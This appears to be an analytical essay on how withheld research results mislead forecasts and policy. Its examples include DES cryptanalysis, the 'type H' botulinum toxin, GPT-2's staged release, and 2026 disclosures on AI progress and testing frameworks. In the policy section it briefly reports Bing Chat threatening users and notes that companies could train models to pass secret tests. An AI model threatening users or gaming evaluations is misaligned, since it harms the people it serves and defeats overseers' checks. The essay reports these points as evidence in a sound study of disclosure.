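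Secrecy made DES look weaker than it was, and it also made some competing ciphers look stronger than they were. While people worried about DES, designers elsewhere were building ciphers without knowing that the method existed. One such cipher was FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Bert den Boer broke an early version in 1988 using some of the same ideas, and Sean Murphy published an attack on FEAL in 1990 that used the full method.

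### Botulinum toxin "type H"

In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, announced the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby and called it type H. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, which are antibodies that block the toxin, but existing antitoxins did not stop type H in the team's tests.

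The team that discovered a new botulinum toxin described it in two papers but left out its genetic sequence. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* explained that the researchers wanted to prevent anyone from making the toxin before an antitoxin existed. Readers therefore learned of the discovery and lacked only the information that would help someone produce or study the toxin.

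Experts generally accepted the alarming result. David Relman, a microbiologist whom the journal had consulted, said that there would be no defence if somebody misused the toxin, according to NPR's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014). In an editorial, he and five other scientists praised the decision to withhold the toxin's sequence. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) called the decision an example of responsible publishing and also said that no countermeasure was available. They knew of no earlier case in which a life sciences journal had left out data for security reasons. They asked how other scientists would get the sequence to confirm the work, which nobody had settled.

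Most scientists were not given the sequence. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011, to test the stockpiled antitoxins. The CDC received the strain in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a German researcher who asked for the sequence, said Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin.

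The California department had also told the media that federal agencies asked it to withhold the sequence, but it later admitted that this was untrue. Federal officials had supported publication and were frustrated mainly because they could not get the strain.

Some specialists doubted the finding early on. Rummel suspected the toxin was only a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years, thought the experiments did not prove it was a new type. He said his laboratory could have settled the question by making and purifying the toxin if it had had the genetic material. Without that material, he could only write a critical letter to the journal, and the California department chose not to reply.

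In June 2015 a team from the CDC and Johnson's university published its own test results. CIDRAP reported that the standard antitoxin, which covers all seven known types, had completely blocked the toxin in mice. The toxin was a hybrid, as Rummel had suspected. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team had used a weaker antitoxin from the US Department of Defense. US Food and Drug Administration scientists had already published the sequence in December 2014, because they knew the CDC's early results were reassuring.

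The false alarm lasted 20 months, from the first papers to the published correction. The CDC had reassuring early results within 11 months of receiving the strain. If it had received the strain in 2011 and worked at the same speed, it could have corrected the mistake before the original papers came out. Paul Keim, one of the six people who had praised the redaction in an editorial, still thought in 2015 that the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence, but he argued that other laboratories should have received it confidentially.

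Later research made the correction less reassuring. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016), in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, found that available antitoxins neutralised the purified toxin and that it was less potent in mice than type A1, the most familiar botulinum toxin. But Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, cite evidence that neutralising it takes about 500 times as much antitoxin as neutralising type A1. They estimate that one vial would protect a patient against up to 54 mouse lethal doses per millilitre of blood serum. The highest level recorded in a case of food poisoning, with type A toxin, is 1,800, so one vial might not be enough for some patients.

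Arnon and his colleague Jason Barash co-wrote the 2019 paper, so they had an interest in showing that their original concern was justified. The later evidence supports a weaker version of their claim. The toxin can be treated, contrary to what experts believed in 2013, but it is unusually hard to treat.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). It published sample texts and test scores but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and abusive posts or to impersonate others online. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

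Six months earlier, Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* had reported that Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of strategy and communications, supported withholding harmful computer science research in rare cases. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested withholding findings that are hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Differential cryptanalysis fits this description well, but GPT-2 fits it poorly because it was mostly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had already described publicly.

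Some press reports described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, while some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Few outsiders could test the full model, and OpenAI had picked the sample texts by hand, although it believed they were fairly typical.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The smallest, with 124 million, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company and four outside research groups learned in those nine months.

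Staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no significant steps towards doing it. These people seemed to know little about the technology, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believe that press coverage of GPT-2 prompted the discussions. If so, announcing that the model was dangerous drew the attention of the people OpenAI was worried about.

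The outside groups showed that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing and got them to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the three larger models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the stories averaged 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the next largest, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

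The fears of immediate harm from GPT-2 were therefore probably exaggerated, but this is the hardest of the four cases to judge. For most of those nine months, almost nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had the full model, so the absence of misuse is only weak evidence that it was harmless. OpenAI also could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. However, withholding GPT-2 did not fully control access, because two groups of students replicated it and one group published a similar model.

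Experience with GPT-3, the next version, suggests that OpenAI had also worried about the wrong kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. Its early safeguards focused on risks such as political disinformation, but many of these people were advertising dubious medical products, role-playing racist fantasies, or doing other things the company had not expected to be common. OpenAI could learn this only after outsiders had started using the model.

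### Who was wrong, and for how long

| Secret | Who was misled | Effect on the apparent danger | How long | What ended the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption of neutrons by carbon | German physicists | Made a graphite reactor look harder to build | January 1941 to at least 1944 | The end of wartime secrecy |
| Design criteria of DES | Critics and users of DES | Made DES look weaker | About 13 years | Rediscovery of the attack |
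| Differential cryptanalysis | Designers of other ciphers | Made their ciphers look safer | About 16 years | Rediscovery of the attack |
| Sequence and strain of "type H" | Experts and the public | Made the toxin look untreatable | 20 months | CDC tests on the strain |
| Full GPT-2 model | Some of the press, and OpenAI to some extent | Probably exaggerated the immediate danger | Nine months | Gradual release and monitoring |

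Outsiders underestimated the danger when they didn't know the finding existed. German physicists never saw Fermi's measurement, and NTT's designers had no reason to test their cipher against an attack they had never heard of. In the toxin and GPT-2 cases, outsiders overestimated the danger because they knew about the claim but could not check it. An AI company that never reports a dangerous test result could lead people to underestimate the danger, as Fermi's silence did. If it announces an alarming result but keeps the methods private, people may overestimate the danger, as they did with the toxin.

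DES belongs to neither group, because nobody had announced a danger but outsiders could see that IBM was hiding its reasons for the design. Some assumed those reasons were sinister.

How long each error lasted depended largely on how easily outsiders could do the work themselves. Students could copy GPT-2 within months because OpenAI had published the general method. Biham and Shamir needed only ordinary computers and an idea, but the open research community took 16 years to find that idea. In the toxin case, the CDC had the skill and equipment from the start but had to wait for a sample.

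The people who withheld results were often mistaken too. Fermi's measurement was flawed, Arnon's team was wrong about the antitoxins, and OpenAI misjudged how people would misuse its models. Only IBM and the NSA seem to have understood correctly what they were hiding. An outsider who learns that experts have withheld a dangerous finding should therefore allow that the finding may be wrong, especially if nobody else has been able to test it.

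### Secrets that have not come out

These comparisons are seriously flawed because we can study only secrets that came out. Secrets that are easy to rediscover or no longer matter are more likely to become public, so a list of known cases will make secrets seem shorter-lived than they usually are.

Suppose that 100 secrets began 50 years ago. Half of them have a 10% chance of coming out each year, and the other half have a 1% chance. By now about 50 of the first kind and 20 of the second would be public. These 70 would have stayed secret for about 14 years on average, but the average for all 100 would be 55 years once the other 30 came out.

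False alarms may also be overrepresented among the known cases, because people are more willing to reveal a secret once it looks harmless or makes them look good. The Food and Drug Administration scientists published the toxin's sequence because an antitoxin seemed to work. If the antitoxin had failed, they might well have kept the sequence secret, and experts would still be correctly describing the toxin as untreatable. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to end the rumours of a trap door. If IBM had built one, it would have had good reason to stay silent.

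Even the story of DES may be incomplete. According to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir responded to Coppersmith's disclosure by challenging him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, and Coppersmith did not answer.

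## Forecasts by people with and without inside information

If withheld results make AI look safer than it is, people who forecast from public evidence should tend to expect dangerous abilities later than they arrive, and people inside the companies should expect them sooner. Few forecasts about AI risk have come due, but later results have tested some, and two sets of private company data became partly public in November 2026.

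### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict events. It describes its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, as the largest yet of expert views on AI and biological weapons. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

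*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Someone who gave both estimates must have thought there was at most a 20% chance of models having these abilities, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to what the experts believed.

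In the winter of 2024–25, most participants expected AI to match the team of virologists in 2030 or later. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and a comparison made with SecureBio, which wrote the test, found that o3 already matched the team, about five years earlier than most participants had forecast.

The forecasters lacked this result because SecureBio published its test in April 2025, after they had answered. Withholding could cause a similar error, but there is no sign that anyone held back a score as too dangerous. Some of the evidence could have come out sooner, because OpenAI's o1, which was on sale by December 2024, already beat the average expert on the harder version of the test. SecureBio restricts access to the questions, so outsiders could not simply run the test on o1 themselves. Fear of misuse may therefore have contributed to the delay.

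Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the large laboratory trial of novices, expecting far more people to succeed than did. Superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) came closer than experts in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Outsiders therefore underestimated AI's performance on a written test but overestimated its help in a laboratory. If withholding were the main cause of their errors, both forecasts should have been too low.

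The same participants also thought that if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, the risk of an outbreak would only double. The 2025 panel had estimated that the risk would rise fivefold if AI scored highly on a written test and had some other abilities. The conditions differ, so the two forecasts don't strictly conflict. But they suggest that forecasters are about as unsure how an ability translates into deaths as they are about the ability itself, and publishing every withheld test result would settle only the uncertainty about the ability.

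### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Yet the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean developers' forum's summary of the survey and its appendix, describes how the groups were polled differently. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll, which was not weighted. Members of the public could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The analysis excluded those answers.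 Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have put the public figure between 31% and 34%.

None of this could explain a gap of 52 points, and the gap isn't confined to scientific discoveries. Employed Americans expected, on average, that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that fills 28% of their working hours, while Anthropic's staff said 75%. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about the consequences.

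Staff may know something the public doesn't, because they work where the unreleased models are and many of them see results before anyone else. But if those models were far ahead of the public ones, staff might also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did, and they mostly didn't. This is weak evidence against this explanation, because staff may have been thinking of public models, or their private evidence may be about how fast AI is improving.

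Sacher and colleagues suspect that the groups differ in their experience of AI, which need not involve inside information. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. An outside programmer who used Anthropic's public models all day might answer much as its staff do.

Self-selection could produce the same gap even if employees had no private evidence. People who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic than people who think it is a passing fad. Optimism would widen the gap, since people tend to overestimate how quickly their own projects will succeed.

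Money may also influence employees' forecasts. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own shares may find it comfortable to believe in rapid progress. However, people who already believe in rapid progress could also be choosing jobs that pay partly in shares.

Anthropic could separate some of these causes with fairly little effort. It could survey employees on their first day to measure self-selection, and again a year later to measure the job's effect on their answers. Comparing staff who use unreleased models with colleagues who don't would isolate the effect of private evidence better than comparing either group with the public, although the first group probably contains more researchers.

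The public's forecasts have moved slightly towards the staff's. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Sampling error alone can't explain a change that large. Even if the public keeps moving and the discovery arrives, the staff could have been right because of temperament or daily use of AI rather than secret results.

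Expertise alone doesn't close the gap between outsiders and insiders. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute published a panel's forecasts of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The staff's answers seem very different, but they were about a single great discovery, which is a much lower bar than mastering every desk job. The panel also answered in April and May, several months before the staff did. Nobody has published answers from both groups to the same question, so the size of the gap between insiders and expert outsiders is unknown.

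### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published previously private data about pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. This created something close to a natural experiment, because outsiders' information changed suddenly and their forecasts could be compared before and after. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a better model has a lower loss. Researchers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that really came next.

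OpenAI's chief scientist explained the decision to release the data in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company hesitated because the figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. The data had therefore been a commercial secret. Their release can show how much outsiders learn from private data, but it is weak evidence about results that companies withhold for fear of misuse.

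The release covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right piece of text used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

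Some outsiders had believed that pretraining was running out of gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as confirmation that they were wrong. The older figures, however, partly support their view. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thezvi noted that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. A claim in late 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled would have been right at the time but badly wrong within a few months.

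No one appears to have polled the same forecasters before and after the release, so its effect on forecasts is hard to judge. Published reactions are mixed. The data made thezvi more confident that progress is accelerating, while the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and there is some concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how newer models divide text into pieces.

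In *gw's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that outsiders should hardly have been surprised. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI had also described a new model, Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A burst of progress after a long delay would produce the same bend in the curve, even if AI had not sped up the research. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is certain. It fits the public facts well, but nobody could have worked out the figure of seven from them.

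Loss is also a poor guide to danger by itself. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. o3 matched the virologists, and a forecaster who relied only on OpenAI's private loss figures in early 2025 would have missed that advance.

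There was already public evidence of faster progress of this other kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four public measures and found an acceleration in three of them, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

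OpenAI also chose what to publish and when. Pachocki was arguing that companies should agree on limits to the pace of development, and a sharp acceleration supports that argument. A company with a flat curve would have had less reason to publish it. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also shows loss falling over time. Curves from two companies are better evidence than a curve from one, but neither shows what the company knows about dangerous uses.

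### A disclosure that did move forecasts

Outsiders had reported a larger change of mind earlier in November, after METR published its 5 November investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the findings. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the previous year. The investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Their reasons were redacted, along with most of the evidence they found most informative.

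Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, and used a simple model to estimate one of the missing quantities, the speed-up in researchers' labour. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows at its old rate while overall progress doubles, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easiest improvements are found first, Cotra raised the estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

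The agreement is striking, but each step depends on an assumption, and staff are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra still called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and thought it pointed to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shifted strongly towards earlier dates for the full automation of AI research. The report showed AI speeding up research by much more than Davidson had expected.

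In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist objects that the doubling was visible in public scores. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, AI agents contributed little to the change, and there is less reason to expect the speed-up to cause further speed-ups.

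Outsiders could therefore see that Anthropic had sped up, but not why. The cause matters more for a forecast than the speed-up itself, and the redactions removed the evidence about the cause. Cotra and Davidson accepted METR's judgement on it, in effect treating the report as an attestation. That is reasonable given METR's access, but two analysts who publish their changes of mind don't represent all forecasters, since people whose estimates stayed the same had less reason to write about it.

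### How to allow for missing results

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that the next large laboratory trial, published or not, will find that AI more than triples novices' success. This takes three steps, and the numbers here are invented.

1. Forecast what a *published* trial would find, with a wide enough upper tail. The few public trials suggest a 65% chance of little or no effect, 30% for a moderate effect and 5% for a large one (more than triple). Because newer models are better and the trials are few, the forecaster changes this to 60%, 30% and 10%.
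2. Write down two or three possible publication rules. One might be that results make no difference to publication. Another might be that trials with large effects are a quarter as likely to come out as the rest, because they are hazardous. A third might be that trials with little effect are half as likely to come out, because nobody writes them up.
3. Recalculate the forecast under each rule. Divide each probability by the relative chance of publication, then rescale so that the total is 100%.

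Under the hazard rule, the 10% for a large effect becomes 10/0.25, or 40. The total is 60 + 30 + 40, or 130, so the chance of a large effect is 40/130, or 31%.

| Assumed publication rule | Little or no effect | Moderate effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results make no difference | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Large effects a quarter as likely to be published | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| Little or no effect half as likely to be published | 75% | 19% | 6% |

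The forecaster can publish all three rows or combine them using stated weights, and either way readers can see where they disagree. With 60% confidence in the first rule and 20% in each of the others, the chance of a large effect is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 31 + 0.2 × 6, or about 13%. Someone more suspicious, who put 40% on the first rule, 50% on the hazard rule and 10% on the last, would get about 20%.

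The first step, widening the tail, matters about as much as the choice of rule. Had the forecaster kept the original 5%, the hazard rule would have raised it to only 17%. A forecast of 0% would stay at 0% under every rule, because reweighting can't restore a possibility that the forecast has excluded. But the forecaster should widen the tail for ordinary reasons, such as small samples and newer models. Widening it out of suspicion about secrecy and then applying the hazard rule would count that suspicion twice.

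Assumptions about which results are withheld should also suit the subject. Researchers have published most of the uplift trials that outsiders know of, including null results and one alarming result, so assuming a strong tendency to withhold dangerous results from trials on written tasks would need some justification. That assumption is easier to defend for a successful laboratory trial with expert participants. Companies usually withhold pretraining loss for competitive reasons, and they might hide either a lead or a failure.

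### Can such an allowance be wrong?

Adjusting a forecast for hidden results is suspiciously convenient. If the published evidence is reassuring, a forecaster can say that the alarming evidence is secret, and no public result will ever prove otherwise. Two people can adjust in opposite directions from the same public record, and neither ever has to change their mind. On this view, forecasting from the published evidence would be more honest.

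But forecasters who use only the published evidence are also making an assumption, the one in the first row of the table. It is no easier to refute from public data than the assumptions in the other two rows.

All three rules can be tested when private results come out. If 20 secret trials became public, we would expect about six to show a large effect under the hazard rule, two under the neutral rule, and one under the last rule. A single trial would be much weaker evidence, since a large effect would triple the odds of the hazard rule relative to the neutral one, and anything smaller would cut those odds by about a quarter. Forecasters therefore need to make many dated predictions before the data appear. If they had written down their guesses about OpenAI's loss curve in October 2026, they could have scored them against the November release.

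Scores can mislead because companies choose which withheld results to release later. If they release only the harmless ones, the hazard rule will look wrong even when it is right. A fairer test would use a set of results chosen in advance. A reviewer with access could check the forecasts against those results and publish only the scores. If a result is never released and no reviewer sees it, the forecast can't be scored, and the most a forecaster can do is publish the unadjusted estimate beside the adjusted one.

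## Policy made on the public record, and safer ways to report

A legislator has to vote for or against a bill, usually with only the public evidence, and can't hedge as a forecaster can by publishing one estimate of a risk that adjusts for hidden results and one that doesn't. If companies withhold their most alarming results, a legislator who waits for public proof will tend to act too late.

### The demand for public proof

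In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed it, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

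Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues made a more careful case that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They also wanted more research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools. Their argument has some merit, because strict rules are expensive and hard to undo, and speculation could justify almost any of them.

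*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

Casper and colleagues' example supports a narrower claim than the one they draw from it. Users had already made the threats public, so Microsoft's silence hid only their cause. The six sources of bias they list would all lead policymakers to overlook or play down harm. They leave out biases that would lead policymakers to overestimate it, such as researchers' habit of publicising their most frightening demonstrations.

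They also point out that five of the 17 people behind the call for evidence had company ties that the article did not list, including a vice president at Meta. The unlisted ties are a good reason to read the article sceptically, but they don't make its argument wrong.

### Act sooner, or demand disclosure?

Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $20 billion. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 5%. The public evidence suggests 2%, but a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that companies are hiding alarming results, in which case the true figure is 10%. The legislator's estimate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%. Allowing for the bias more than doubles the estimate but still doesn't justify the rule. If the legislator thought there was a 40% chance that companies were hiding such results, the estimate would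 be 5.2% and the rule would be worth its cost.

Suppose the legislator can first make companies reveal the hidden results, and pass the rule only if they are bad. With a suspicion of 30%, the expected cost is 0.3 × $1 billion for the rule plus 0.7 × 2% × $20 billion for the remaining risk, or $580 million. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $880 million, so disclosure is worth up to $300 million. With a suspicion of 40%, it is worth up to $360 million.

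A known bias is therefore a strong argument for disclosure, but a weaker one for acting at once. To justify acting at once, the legislator needs some reason to believe the hidden results are bad enough to change the decision. But waiting for disclosure is better only if the disaster is unlikely to happen in the meantime and companies can't redact the results that matter.

Casper and colleagues take a similar position. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules on *what* developers may do, but argue that it is also a reason to hurry rules on *how* developers work, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Food law uses both kinds of rule, banning some ingredients and requiring labels for the rest. By their count in February 2025, the European Union (EU) fully met nine of 15 goals for gathering evidence about AI, and the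 United States met one.

Bommasani and colleagues also supported incident reporting and a registry, but did not say what regulators should do about either. The two groups disagree more about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence than about whether governments need more of it.

A disclosure law can also backfire. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a dangerous design may later help somebody sue them. If a law makes companies publish whatever test results they have, some will run fewer tests or write less down, so the law has to require the tests as well as the reports.

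### Advocates who cannot give their reasons

Secrecy can also delay action by making well-founded warnings less convincing. Some people who work in biosecurity complain that advocates make outsiders suspicious by asking for expensive policies without fully explaining why, out of concern that the explanation might help an attacker.

Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and they last only about five years. To justify that expense, an advocate would have to describe the pathogens that might make the respirators necessary, and advocates avoid that kind of detail. An official who hears only the price can't tell whether the advocate's fear is well founded.

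Newcomers to biosecurity have the same difficulty, so many adopt senior colleagues' conclusions without being able to check them. When ten experts agree, nine of them may therefore be trusting the private reasoning of the tenth. The evidence for these complaints is anecdotal, but they fit the botulinum toxin case, where experts accepted an alarming claim that few of them could test.

### What companies may redact

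In 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These descriptions could help readers tell worrying redactions from commercial ones. But they also give a company that wants to look safe a reason to call a hazardous finding a trade secret, and SB 53 does not routinely send the unredacted text to anyone who could check. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

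In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI give regulators more information than they give the public. The AI Office receives their frameworks and model reports unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The public may receive only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk. Companies can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

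The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but does not define the term, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

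### The secret US testing framework

The US federal government has withheld its testing rules as well as some test results. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that officials discussed a draft with companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 August, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework would probably cover government access to models up to 30 days before release.

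Some details came out anyway. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework excludes open models and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a closed model within its scope. According to The Next Web, the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for reviewing a model are classified, but the framework itself is not. An official said the government was still not obliged to "broadcast them to everyone".

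Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government refused to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, says that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. As of November 2026, the framework was still secret.

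One of the records is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for withholding it, including the one for classified information. That seems to contradict what the official said in August, unless the document includes the classified threshold. Outsiders know this only because the government had to give Protect Democracy an index of what it was withholding. The index also lets them know the total number of records that officials found.

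The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret, because companies could train their models to pass them and attackers might learn which abilities to look for. These reasons don't apply to everything Protect Democracy requested, such as which "trusted partners" the framework names and what legal authority the government relied on. Secrecy may also mean that officials see fewer models. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for a review they know little about.

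### Informed officials and uninformed researchers

The US government has gained access to AI models while sharing less of what it finds with the public. In May 2026 the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main testing unit, to pause public reports on its reviews.

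If officials now ask a company to delay a model, outside researchers can't tell whether the secret tests justified the request. If officials raise no objection, researchers can't tell whether the model passed its tests or nobody tested it. Researchers also use the public record to choose what to study, so they may neglect a danger that officials already know is serious.

When a test is classified, officials also lose the corrections that outsiders can make to a public one, such as adding the human experts' scores missing from Google DeepMind's Gemini report. They may not know the whole truth either, because the review is voluntary and excludes open models.

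Governments also withhold results from each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, advises the British and American institutes not to share test results with other countries' institutes by default before a model's release, and to decide case by case afterwards. A leak could show attackers which abilities to pursue. Companies might also stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much, especially if no law requires them to cooperate. An institute with a legal right to test models could publish more with less risk of losing access to them.

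### Publishing the size of an effect without the method

The simplest remedy is to publish the size of an effect and withhold the details that would help someone reproduce it. Anyone averaging the published results would then still count the alarming ones.

If an exact figure seems too revealing, a laboratory can report a range. The results of the ten imaginary uplift trials averaged 12 points. Suppose the laboratories report only that five results were between 0 and 9, three between 10 and 24, and two between 25 and 50. Readers would still know that two trials found an effect of 25 points or more, and they could work out that the average is between 8 and 21.7. Hiding the two highest results would have cut the public average to 6.25.

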